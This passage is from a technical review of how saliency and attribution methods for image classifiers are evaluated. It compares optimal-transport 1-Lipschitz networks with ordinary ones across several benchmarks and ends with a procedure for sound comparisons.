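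Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient of an ideally trained OTNN points along the line between an image and its counterpart in the other class. If the classes are separable and m is small enough, the nearest image on the decision boundary is x − f(x)∇f(x). The same step on an ordinary network usually looks like noise. On an OTNN for handwritten digits, a step ten times as long visibly turns a 0 into other digits. The altered ImageNet photographs are not convincing, probably because a transport between each pair of 1,000 classes is hard to define.

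The theorem is a good argument for using Saliency to find which pixels would have to change for the class to change. μFidelity tests how much the score falls when pixels are missing, which the theorem does not cover.

### The networks and datasets

For each of four datasets, the study uses one OTNN and one ordinary network with the same number of layers and neurons.

| Dataset | Network type | OTNN | Ordinary network |
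| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST, 10 classes | VGG | about 88.5% accuracy | 88.5% |
| CelebA, 22 yes-or-no labels | VGG | 81% sensitivity, 82% specificity | varies by label |
| Cat vs Dog | ResNet50 | 96% accuracy | 98% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet50 | 67% accuracy | 75% |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers on faces that have an attribute, and specificity is the share of correct answers on faces that lack it. An OTNN with twice as many parameters reached 70% on ImageNet, but it appears only in the comparison with human attention below. OTNNs take three to six times as long to train.

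All CelebA results in the main table are for a single label, whether the face has a moustache. Serrurier and colleagues report that the other labels gave similar results. Only 4% of the faces have a moustache, so if they drew the 1,000 test images at random, about 960 of the maps explain a prediction of no moustache.

### The same method on two networks

The next two tables give μFidelity for all five methods. In each cell, the OTNN comes first and the ordinary network second. Higher scores are better.

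With uniform noise as the baseline:

| Dataset | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Gradient-times-Input | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.114 / −0.001 | −0.005 / −0.013 | −0.017 / −0.009 | 0.215 / 0.020 |
| CelebA | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.248 / 0.018 | 0.149 / 0.093 | 0.168 / 0.074 | 0.028 / 0.002 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.012 / −0.004 | 0.022 / 0.024 | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.101 / 0.052 |
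| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.001 / −0.002 | 0.046 / 0.022 | 0.009 / 0.000 | 0.029 / 0.046 |

With zeros as the baseline:

| Dataset | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Gradient-times-Input | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.332 / 0.052 | 0.543 / 0.134 | 0.479 / 0.079 | 0.161 / 0.046 |
| CelebA | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.324 / 0.091 | 0.400 / 0.125 | 0.439 / 0.093 | 0.127 / 0.061 |
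| Cat vs Dog | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.011 / −0.004 | 0.037 / 0.027 | 0.019 / 0.004 | 0.136 / 0.049 |
| ImageNet | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.057 / 0.023 | 0.020 / −0.001 | 0.048 / 0.068 |

The OTNN scores higher in 35 of the 40 pairs. In three of the other five, the scores differ by less than 0.01, which could be due to chance. The remaining two are Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where the ordinary network scores higher under both baselines.

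Serrurier and colleagues also point out that Saliency on an OTNN scores higher than any method on the corresponding ordinary network. This is true for all four datasets and both baselines, although the margin on Cat vs Dog under uniform noise is small (0.091 against 0.080).

The advantage depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet, Saliency scores 60 times as high on the OTNN as on the ordinary network when the baseline is uniform noise, but only three times as high when it is zeros. The difference between the two scores is a safer measure when one of them is close to zero, and it falls from 0.236 to 0.098.

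Most of these scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.240 leaves about 94% of the variance in the output unexplained. Even the highest score in the tables, 0.543 for Integrated Gradients on FashionMNIST, leaves about 70% unexplained. Some of this variance may be impossible for any map to explain, because of interactions between pixels or random draws in the baseline.

### Five methods on the same network

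Each row of the tables compares the five methods. On the FashionMNIST OTNN, their ranking depends almost entirely on the baseline. With a uniform-noise baseline, the order from best to worst is Grad-CAM, Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient-times-Input. With a zero baseline, it is Integrated Gradients, Gradient-times-Input, SmoothGrad, Saliency and Grad-CAM. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is −0.9. On the ImageNet OTNN, the order is the same under both baselines.

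The table gives this correlation for all eight networks.

| Network | FashionMNIST | CelebA | Cat vs Dog | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTNN | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking with nearly equal scores lowers the correlation by 0.1, so correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 are close to full agreement.

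On FashionMNIST, the two methods that multiply by the input score highest when pixels are replaced with zeros, but about zero when they are replaced with uniform noise. The linear model predicts this reversal for images with large black backgrounds.

The agreement on the photographs may simply be due to pixel scale. If their pixel values span about 255 units and the noise comes from [0, 1], the noise baseline differs from zero by at most one unit, so the two tests are almost the same. The ordinary Cat vs Dog network fits this explanation very well, since no method's score changes by more than 0.005 between the baselines. The loss settings also fit, since the margin m, which is in the same units as the pixels, was 18 for Cat vs Dog but 0.5 for FashionMNIST.

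The scaling hypothesis is plausible for Cat vs Dog but doubtful for ImageNet, where m was only 0.05. On ImageNet, Saliency on the OTNN drops from 0.240 to 0.147 when zeros replace the noise, a far larger change than two nearly identical baselines should produce.

Serrurier and colleagues describe Saliency as consistently among the top methods on OTNNs. It ranks second, second, second and first on the four datasets under uniform noise, and fourth, third, second and first under zeros. Its average rank is 2.1 on the OTNNs and 2.7 on the ordinary networks. Saliency therefore improves a lot from ordinary networks to OTNNs, but its rank among the methods improves only slightly. On Cat vs Dog, it even drops from first on the ordinary network to second on the OTNN, behind Grad-CAM.

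They also write that the scores of Saliency and the other methods are very similar on OTNNs. This is roughly true of Saliency and SmoothGrad on CelebA, but not on ImageNet, where Saliency scores 0.240 and the runner-up 0.046.

### Stability and the SmoothGrad distance

The published stability results cover only three methods. Lower is better, and the OTNN again comes first.

| Dataset | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
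| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.55 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.79 |
| CelebA | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.87 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The OTNN is more stable in all 12 pairs, a clear improvement, but its maps are still not very stable. Shuffling the lowest-scoring 84% of the pixels and leaving the rest in order would give a value of 0.59, though the change might barely show in a heatmap.

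The three methods are nearly tied on the OTNNs, differing by at most 0.06 on any dataset. The table has no results for Grad-CAM or Gradient-times-Input, so it cannot show which of the five methods is the most stable.

The last metric is the distance between the Saliency map and the SmoothGrad map.

| | FashionMNIST | CelebA | Cat vs Dog | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTNN | 0.0075 | 0.00031 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
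| Ordinary | 0.070 | 0.14 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ordinary divided by OTNN | 9.3 | 450 | 1.11 | 1.16 |

The FashionMNIST and CelebA results support the conclusion that OTNNs don't need averaging. On the photographs, ordinary networks and OTNNs have almost the same tiny distance, so by the same reasoning the ordinary networks wouldn't need averaging either.

### Three results that are hard to explain

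Three results in these tables are surprising: SmoothGrad is often less stable than Saliency, SmoothGrad has almost no fidelity on ImageNet, and the distances on photographs are close to zero for every network. The explanations below are hypotheses that the published numbers can only partly test.

SmoothGrad is less stable than Saliency on three of the four ordinary networks, even though it averages over 50 noisy copies of the input, which should make a map steadier. The gap is large on CelebA (0.95 against 0.77). One possible reason is that SmoothGrad's maps have signs, while Saliency ignores them. If so, Integrated Gradients, which also has signs, should be less stable than Saliency too. It is less stable on CelebA and Cat vs Dog, but equally stable on ImageNet and more stable on FashionMNIST.

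Another possible reason is sampling error, because SmoothGrad draws new noise for each map. A CelebA image has about 116,000 colour values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per value moves the image by about 68 in Euclidean distance. If the stability radius of 0.3 is also a Euclidean distance, the noise moves the image more than 200 times as far as the stability test does.

Sampling error alone could produce a value of 0.95 only if the gradient of a typical pixel varied about 31 times as much between noisy copies as the exact SmoothGrad scores vary between pixels. That ratio is large, but it may be plausible because the gradients of ordinary networks are very noisy. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same image would show whether sampling error is responsible. Sampling error cannot explain why Integrated Gradients is less stable than Saliency on CelebA (0.87 against 0.77), because Integrated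 Gradients involves no random draws.

The signs of the pixel scores better explain SmoothGrad's low fidelity on ImageNet, where it scores between −0.002 and 0.002 with both networks and both baselines. If each of the 600 or so pixels in a grid cell had a score of +1 or −1 at random, the scores would typically sum to about 25 or −25, while their absolute values would sum to 600. The signed sum would then contain very little information about how much the network uses the cell.

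If this hypothesis is right, methods without negative scores should do better on the photographs. Saliency or Grad-CAM is indeed the best method in all eight comparisons on Cat vs Dog and ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues noticed that the other methods gave more erratic fidelity results on the ResNets, but didn't suggest a reason. The signed methods can do well on FashionMNIST, where the cells are much smaller.

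CelebA is an exception. A cell has about 100 pixels, which should be enough for scores to cancel, but SmoothGrad and Saliency have nearly the same fidelity on the OTNN (0.248 and 0.244 with noise, 0.324 and 0.325 with zeros). This would be quite a coincidence if only one map had signed values. Perhaps the CelebA experiments, which were already in the first version of the study, took absolute values of the SmoothGrad map and the later ones did not. Xplique's SmoothGrad page is consistent with both possibilities, since its formula averages signed gradients but its description of the code refers to averaging Saliency maps.

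If the CelebA maps all used absolute values, signs cannot explain why SmoothGrad was so unstable on the ordinary CelebA network. Sampling error would be the more likely cause.

The distances on photographs may be tiny because the noise was too weak to change the gradient. The recommended noise level on the same Xplique page is about 20% of the input range, or 51 if the range is 255, but Serrurier and colleagues used 0.2, the default on that page.

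But if the noise leaves the gradient almost unchanged, the smaller step in the stability test should leave the order of the pixels almost unchanged too. The test used a radius of 0.15, which is less than the noise level whether the radius applies to each value or to the whole step. The stability scores on ImageNet should therefore be close to 0, but they are 0.60 and 0.74 for Saliency.

The distances also conflict with the fidelity scores. On the ImageNet OTNN, Saliency and SmoothGrad are only 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ apart, yet one has a μFidelity of 0.240 and the other 0.001. Nearly identical maps would have nearly the same fidelity. So unless the gradients were extremely small, the maps used to compute the distance must have differed in sign or scale from those used in the fidelity test. The gradients should not be that small on this network, because an ideally trained OTNN has gradients of length 1.

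Oddly, the four distances on photographs are also nearly the same for two datasets and two very different kinds of network, and they are close to the relative rounding error of single-precision numbers, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding or rescaling may have determined these values more than the networks did. Either way, a ratio of 1.16 on ImageNet is no evidence that the OTNN has the steadier gradient.

### Can scores from different networks be compared?

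Serrurier and colleagues chose μFidelity and rank stability for their main table because correlations have the same scale on every network. But a network may score higher because its maps are more accurate, its behaviour is easier to describe with a map, or it reacts differently to the test images.

The results provide some evidence on the second possibility. On FashionMNIST and CelebA with zeros, all five methods score at least twice as high on the OTNN, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, to which the theorem about gradients doesn't apply. This shared improvement suggests that pixels interact less in the OTNN. But on ImageNet with uniform noise, Saliency rises from 0.004 to 0.240 while Grad-CAM falls from 0.046 to 0.029. A simpler network cannot fully explain these opposite changes, so the Saliency map itself probably fits the OTNN better.

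A patch of noise or black pixels may also cause a sudden change in the output of an ordinary network, whereas the output of an OTNN cannot change by more than the distance between the original image and the altered one. If fewer of the changes in the OTNN's output are artefacts, its μFidelity rises even if its maps are no more accurate.

Besides the 1-Lipschitz limit, the two kinds of network differ in their activations, normalisation and pooling layers, losses and training schedules. For ImageNet, the ordinary network was a ready-made one from the TensorFlow machine-learning library, while Serrurier and colleagues trained the OTNN themselves.

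The loss alone could matter a good deal. *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (Béthune, Boissin and Serrurier, 2022) shows that the loss settings are crucial to the balance between accuracy and robustness in Lipschitz networks. In the comparison of the five methods, the hinge weight λ ranges from 5 on FashionMNIST to 500 on ImageNet. Testing a 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss would help separate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint from that of the loss. Without that test, the results apply to the OTNN's constraint and loss in combination.

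The networks also differ in accuracy. The ImageNet OTNN has an error rate of 33%, against 25% for the ordinary network, and nobody knows whether this raises or lowers μFidelity. There is also only one network of each kind per dataset. Ye and Farnia found that maps can change considerably when the same kind of network is trained on different images, so some of the smaller differences might disappear if the networks were retrained.

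None of this affects comparisons between methods on the same network, which also use the same test images and loss. Those comparisons have their own problems with baselines and signs, but these are separate from the question of whether an OTNN is easier to explain.

### Deletion, Insertion and Robustness-Sr

Serrurier and colleagues also ranked the five methods and RISE on FashionMNIST and CelebA by Deletion, Insertion and a measure called Robustness-Sr. The table gives the rank of Saliency.

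| Test | OTNN | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion with zeros, CelebA | 2 | 1 |
| Deletion with zeros, FashionMNIST | 4 | 5 |
| Insertion with zeros, CelebA | 6 | 6 |
| Insertion with zeros, FashionMNIST | 4 | 6 |
| Robustness-Sr, CelebA | 1 | 2 |
| Robustness-Sr, FashionMNIST | 3 | 4 |

The paper states that Saliency mostly ranks higher on the OTNN in Deletion and Insertion, but its own numbers show this in two of four cases, with one tie and one lower rank. Some methods with different ranks also have close scores. For Deletion on the CelebA OTNN, five of the six methods score between 6.96 and 7.09.

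The clearest result against Saliency is on CelebA, where it comes last in Insertion on both networks. Its area on the OTNN is 10.06, compared with 15.50 for RISE. Serrurier and colleagues suspect that the baseline influences 1-Lipschitz networks particularly strongly, and they added Robustness-Sr because it needs no baseline.

Robustness-Sr is based on the smallest change to the highest-scoring pixels alone that alters the predicted class. The score is the area under the curve of this change's length against the number of pixels allowed to change. Lower is better, because a small change to the pixels a good map selects should be enough to alter the prediction.

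For a linear model, it is easy to work out which map does best. If only the pixels in a set S may change, and they may take any value, the shortest change that brings the score to zero has length

|f(x)| / √(Σᵢ∈S wᵢ²)

The length is smallest when S contains the pixels with the largest absolute weights, which are the ones Saliency selects. In the four-pixel example with w = (−4, 3, 2, 1) and an output of 6, Saliency's order gives lengths of 1.5, 1.2, 1.11 and 1.10 for one, two, three and four pixels. Gradient-times-Input's order gives 2, 1.66, 1.60 and 1.10.

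Robustness-Sr therefore needs no baseline, but it has a built-in bias toward Saliency, for the same reason that μFidelity with zeros is biased toward Gradient-times-Input. On an OTNN, the metric and Saliency overlap even more closely, because the nearest adversarial example lies in the direction of the gradient. Saliency's first place on CelebA is thus expected, and its third place on FashionMNIST, behind Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, is a little disappointing.

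The scores cannot show which network has the better maps. On CelebA, Saliency scores 11.64 on the OTNN and 7.38 on the ordinary network because the OTNN is harder to fool. Serrurier and colleagues make the same point.

### Agreement with people and with a known answer

Another kind of evidence is how well Saliency maps agree with human ones. The ClickMe dataset records which parts of ImageNet photographs people consider important for recognising the object. Serrurier and colleagues measured the agreement using code from an earlier study, which had tested more than 100 networks. Some of their results are below.

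| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger OTNN | 70.0% | 0.57 |
| OTNN | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| ResNet50 trained to agree with people | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |

The OTNN agrees with people more than any other network tested, including one trained to do so. The paper concludes that OTNNs rely less on accidental features of the images, such as a typical background.

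This conclusion assumes that the maps are accurate, but an ordinary network may really use pixels that a person would ignore. A cleaner map can also agree better with human maps even if the network uses the same parts of the image, because human maps tend to be smooth and noise in the gradient lowers the correlation with any smooth pattern. On CelebA, the OTNN's Saliency maps seem much less noisy, since they compress to 9.48 kB as JPEG files, compared with 16.84 kB for the ordinary network.

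Adversarial training also usually makes gradients less noisy, but the adversarially trained ResNet50 does no better than the ordinary one, which counts against noise as the only explanation. However, the adversarially trained network is almost as accurate as the ordinary one, so its training may have been too mild to change the gradients much.

One small experiment uses images in which some pixels are known to be unrelated to the label. Each BlockMNIST image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 in one block and a meaningless pattern in another. Serrurier and colleagues trained a small OTNN on these images and counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels were in the meaningless block. They took the values for the other two networks from an earlier paper.

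| Share of pixels selected | OTNN | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | under 1% | under 1% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 16.7% | 47.5% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 29.9% | 48.4% |

The ordinary network's Saliency map is hardly better than a random choice between the blocks, while the other two networks' maps highlight almost only the digit at first. The share of highlighted pixels outside the digit rises later because the digit has a limited number of pixels. The OTNN has no advantage over adversarial training here, which suggests that robustness in general may be enough to produce such maps.

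This test still leaves open whether the map or the network is wrong. The ordinary network's output may depend on the pattern even though the pattern is useless for predicting the label, and a correct map would then highlight it. Erasing the pattern and measuring how much the output changes would settle this.

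## Whether the metrics agree, and how to run a sound comparison

A metric cannot measure fidelity well if its results are inconsistent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) tests for consistency using statistics that psychologists use to check questionnaires and exams. It examines whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order on different images, whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image, and whether different metrics agree about the maps of one method. A metric that passes these checks is reliable, but it may still measure something other than fidelity.

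Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. They used three fidelity metrics to compare Saliency, Gradient-times-Input, Deep SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the layers), with an edge detector as a control.

- The single-pixel correlation is the Pearson correlation between a pixel's score and the fall in output when only that pixel changes. They estimated it from 100 pixels per image.
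- Highest-first removal gives the average fall in output while up to 100 pixels disappear in order of score. This is Deletion with the area measured above the curve, so higher is better.
- Lowest-first removal starts from the other end of the ranking, so lower is better.

### Rankings from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's α to measure how consistently a metric ranks the methods across images. It is defined as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With this many images, α nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings for pairs of images.

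| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Highest first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Highest first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lowest first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and the highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48. That value depends on including the edge detector, whose rank is easier to predict than the ranks of the real methods. Without the edge detector, the single-pixel correlation with mean-colour replacement ranks the methods almost independently on each image.

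Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are a poor guide to the quality of maps for future images. This is true of single images, but an average over many images can still be stable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n raters as nα/(1 + (n − 1)α). If each image counts as a rater and α = 0.04, the reliability is 0.81 for 100 images and 0.998 for 10,000. A second test set of 10,000 similar images would therefore probably give the same average ranking, even though that ranking is almost no help in predicting the ranking on the next image. A doctor looking at one scan needs information about that scan, which a table of averages does not contain.

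### Agreement between fidelity metrics

The table gives the Spearman correlations between pairs of metrics over all test images. The metrics use mean-colour replacement except where the table lists random colours.

| Pair of metrics | Saliency | Gradient-times-Input | Deep SHAP | Deep Taylor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-pixel and highest first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Highest first and lowest first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
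| Highest first, mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

In the second row, a high value is good for one metric and bad for the other, so the two would correlate negatively if they agreed. The correlation of 0.77 for Deep SHAP therefore means that maps that score well on one metric tend to score badly on the other. The images themselves are a likely cause. If the output for an image falls whichever pixels one removes, both values are high regardless of the map. Subtracting the score of a random ordering of the same image's pixels would remove much of this effect.

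The average rankings also conflicted. With mean-colour replacement, Gradient-times-Input did best when the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first and worst when the lowest-scoring pixels were. The edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best in the lowest-first test. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information needed for classification. Gradient-times-Input and Deep SHAP were at a disadvantage in this test because their lowest scores are negative, so evidence against the class was removed first. On the 1,600 images that the network classified less confidently, both methods did better than a random order.

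In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues examined whether metrics agree about which methods are best on average. They used Quantus to compute 14 metrics for nine attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

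On ImageNet, μFidelity and a single-feature correlation ranked the methods fairly similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 on a ResNet-50 and 0.73 on a VGG-16. But no pair of fidelity metrics had a significant correlation on all three combinations of network and dataset. The stability metrics agreed much better, with a τ of at least 0.88 between maximum and average sensitivity in every case. These two differ only in how they summarise the same changes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

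### Maps that should fail

Stassin and colleagues also scored three dummy maps: random values, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre. No fidelity metric consistently ranked all three last. Deletion ranked the random map well on a ResNet-50, perhaps because scattered replacement pixels disrupt the network by themselves. The fixed spot had perfect sensitivity, as does any map that stays the same when the image changes. The local Lipschitz estimate ranked the edge detector among the best methods, although edges change when the image does.

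The central spot and the edge detector are imperfect controls for fidelity. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so the spot may well cover the pixels that matter, and edges often follow the object's outline. A good score for either therefore does not always mean that the metric is broken. A random map does not track the object, so a good score for it suggests a fault in the metric, unless the score results from the removed pixels being scattered.

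Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) developed a more systematic test in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Their tool, MetaQuantus, first changes the images or the network's weights slightly, which should leave a metric's scores and its ranking of methods nearly unchanged. It then makes disruptive changes, which should alter the metric's results. A good metric has to pass both parts. One that returns random numbers fails the first part, and one that always returns the same number fails the second.

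This test checks reliability, and a metric can be reliable without measuring fidelity. For example, a metric that only counts high-scoring pixels might resist small changes and react to large ones. The test also can't settle whether a zero or a uniform baseline is right, since μFidelity could behave consistently under each but rank the methods differently depending on which is used.

### Networks with known answers

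In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that they knew exactly what each one computes. One returns a weighted sum of its inputs, for example, and in another some features cancel the effect of others. Lee and colleagues derived the correct scores by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on data that followed the same rules.

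The table gives the mean squared errors of the two methods that also appear in the comparison by Serrurier and colleagues.

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients, handmade | Integrated Gradients, trained | Gradient-times-Input, handmade | Gradient-times-Input, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
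| Interacting features | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Meaningful zero values | 0.000 | 0.345 | 11.899 | 0.953 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.034 | 3.287 | 0.066 |

Integrated Gradients passes every test on the handmade networks except the one with cancelling features. Gradient-times-Input fails four of the six tests. Its largest error is on features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as heart rate, because it always gives an input of 0 a score of 0.

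The perfect scores do not carry over to the trained networks. Some of the error there may come from the networks themselves, since a trained network can deviate from the rule it was meant to learn. On the data with meaningful zeros, the trained networks' own predictions had a mean squared error of 1.1. Both methods fail on the handmade network with cancelling features but do better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handmade network pushes the gradients of its hidden units to zero, while a trained one spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

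The known answers also depend on what an attribution method is meant to measure. Here they describe contributions, so Saliency, which measures slopes, would fail even on a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues did not test Saliency.

Lee and colleagues created test images by placing shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, then measured how much of the attribution fell on the foreground. For Integrated Gradients, the share was 95% on a convolutional network and 68% on a vision transformer when the backgrounds were unrelated to the class. When certain objects appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, the shares fell to 53% and 49%, as expected if the networks had learned to use the background. The gap between the two architectures is harder to interpret, because the transformer may use more of the background or its maps may be less accurate.

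### Eleven methods on three architectures

The correct attributions for a trained network are unknown, so larger benchmarks use indirect metrics. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on three networks: a ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, including CT slices, retinal images, tissue samples and breast ultrasound. The 11 methods include all five that Serrurier and colleagues compared except Gradient-times-Input.

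Kowsar and colleagues ranked 11 methods on each of six metrics (Insertion, Deletion, infidelity, max-sensitivity, PIC and AIC) and averaged each method's six ranks to get an overall result. PIC and AIC measure the network's confidence or accuracy after the highest-scoring regions of a blurred image are restored. A lower average rank is better, and a method ranked at random would be expected to average 6.

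The table uses the ranks from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Its last column is the mean over the ten medical datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-Base, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet | ResNet-50, medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 6.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.93 |
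| Plain gradient | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 5.42 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM ranks best of these four methods and the plain gradient worst, for every network. On the medical images, with the same ResNet-50 architecture, the plain gradient ranks first and Grad-CAM last. In this table, the type of image therefore changes the ranking more than the architecture does. The ranks on the medical datasets are also closer to 6, so no method leads by much there.

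An average rank can hide disagreement between metrics. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best Insertion area of the 11 methods (0.630) and the worst Deletion area (0.165). On breast ultrasound, it has the worst Insertion area (0.474) and the best Deletion area (0.411). Averaging the ranks makes Grad-CAM look mediocre on ultrasound, although it ranks last on one metric and first on the other.

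Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and their results support this. Their recommendations for particular networks are less secure, because the main table and the supplement give different ranks for the same ImageNet experiments. In the main table, SmoothGrad has the best rank on CLIP, 2.83, and they recommend it for natural images on that network. The supplement gives its rank as 5.50, and recomputing the ranks from the supplement's scores also gives 5.50. Grad-CAM's rank on CLIP is better in the supplement (3.67) than in the main table (6.17).

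The PIC and AIC columns are identical in the ImageNet and ResNet-50 results, down to the standard deviations, although the two metrics should measure different things. The average therefore seems to count one metric twice. Counting it once moves Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 from second place among the 11 methods to a tie for third. On several medical datasets, this metric is exactly 0.500 for Grad-CAM with no variation between images, so it provides no information about the quality of the maps.

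Occlusion's max-sensitivity, a measure of stability, is exactly zero for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to Occlusion's fixed sliding window, but the window is also fixed on the transformers, where the value is almost 0.5. A slightly different image should produce at least a slightly different map, so a rounding or implementation problem seems more likely.

They also report that methods differ far more in stability than in infidelity, which ranges only from 0.075 to 0.090 on the ResNet-50. But before computing the metrics, they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which discards the magnitudes that infidelity tests. The narrow range may therefore be weak evidence about the methods.

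CLIP and ViT-Base rank the methods differently in the main table. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to training because, they say, both networks use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. However, the supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches for ImageNet. Its Grad-CAM maps would then have 196 cells instead of 49, so resolution could also explain some of the difference.

### A procedure for comparing methods

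Most of the problems above take fairly little work to fix. The order of the steps matters somewhat, because an early mistake can make later results meaningless.

1. Write down the question and test the code on a model with a known answer. In the four-pixel linear example with a zero baseline, μFidelity should be −0.2 for Saliency, 0.91 for SmoothGrad and 1.0 for Gradient-times-Input. A different result may mean that the program uses Spearman correlation, takes absolute values or has the wrong baseline. Lee and colleagues found an error in Captum, a widely used attribution library, in this way. Its version of DeepLIFT gave large scores to features that couldn't affect the output, and the error disappeared once they applied the normalisation at the right layer.

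2. Fix the sign and normalisation of the maps. Hooker and colleagues' signed gradients did no better than random, while their squared gradients did slightly better. Someone who isn't sure which convention suits the question can run both for every method, but should not mix signed and absolute maps in one table without marking them. Maps for infidelity should keep their original scale.

3. Include random and constant maps. In the breast MRI study, only the random ranking revealed that black patches had made the test almost useless. A strictly constant map leaves μFidelity undefined, so a fixed central spot is a practical substitute there. Grad-CAM should also have a random map of its own resolution as a control, since removing patches affects a network differently from removing scattered pixels.

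4. Use several baselines and report them separately. Stassin and colleagues found that changing the baseline could reduce the agreement between two Deletion rankings to a τ below 0.2. Black, mean colour and blur are too similar to reveal this, so at least one baseline should be noisy. If the ranking changes, the question from the first step decides which result is relevant.

5. Match the grid to the resolution of the maps. A 9 × 9 grid suits Grad-CAM but lets the signed scores of a pixel-level map cancel within each cell. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, a paper on splitting a prediction into the contributions of single features, removed whole regions to evaluate class activation maps because removing single pixels doesn't suit such coarse maps. For a comparison between coarse and fine methods, it is best to run the test at two grid sizes and check whether the order changes.

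6. Report intervals over images, and compute them from paired differences. All methods can use the same images, so one can subtract their scores image by image. If the scores of two methods have a correlation of 0.67, the highest average that Tomsett and colleagues found, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by about 40%. It also helps to report how often one method beats the other. A method with a clearly better average may still lose on 45% of the images.

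7. Compare maps for stability only if the prediction stays the same, and report how many pairs remain. Otherwise, a map that correctly follows a change of class counts as unstable. For SmoothGrad and other random methods, the instability between two runs on the same image should appear next to the result.

8. Compare methods within one network before comparing networks. The OTNN raised the scores of all five methods on FashionMNIST with a zero baseline, which says little about any one method. A comparison between networks also needs several trained copies of each.

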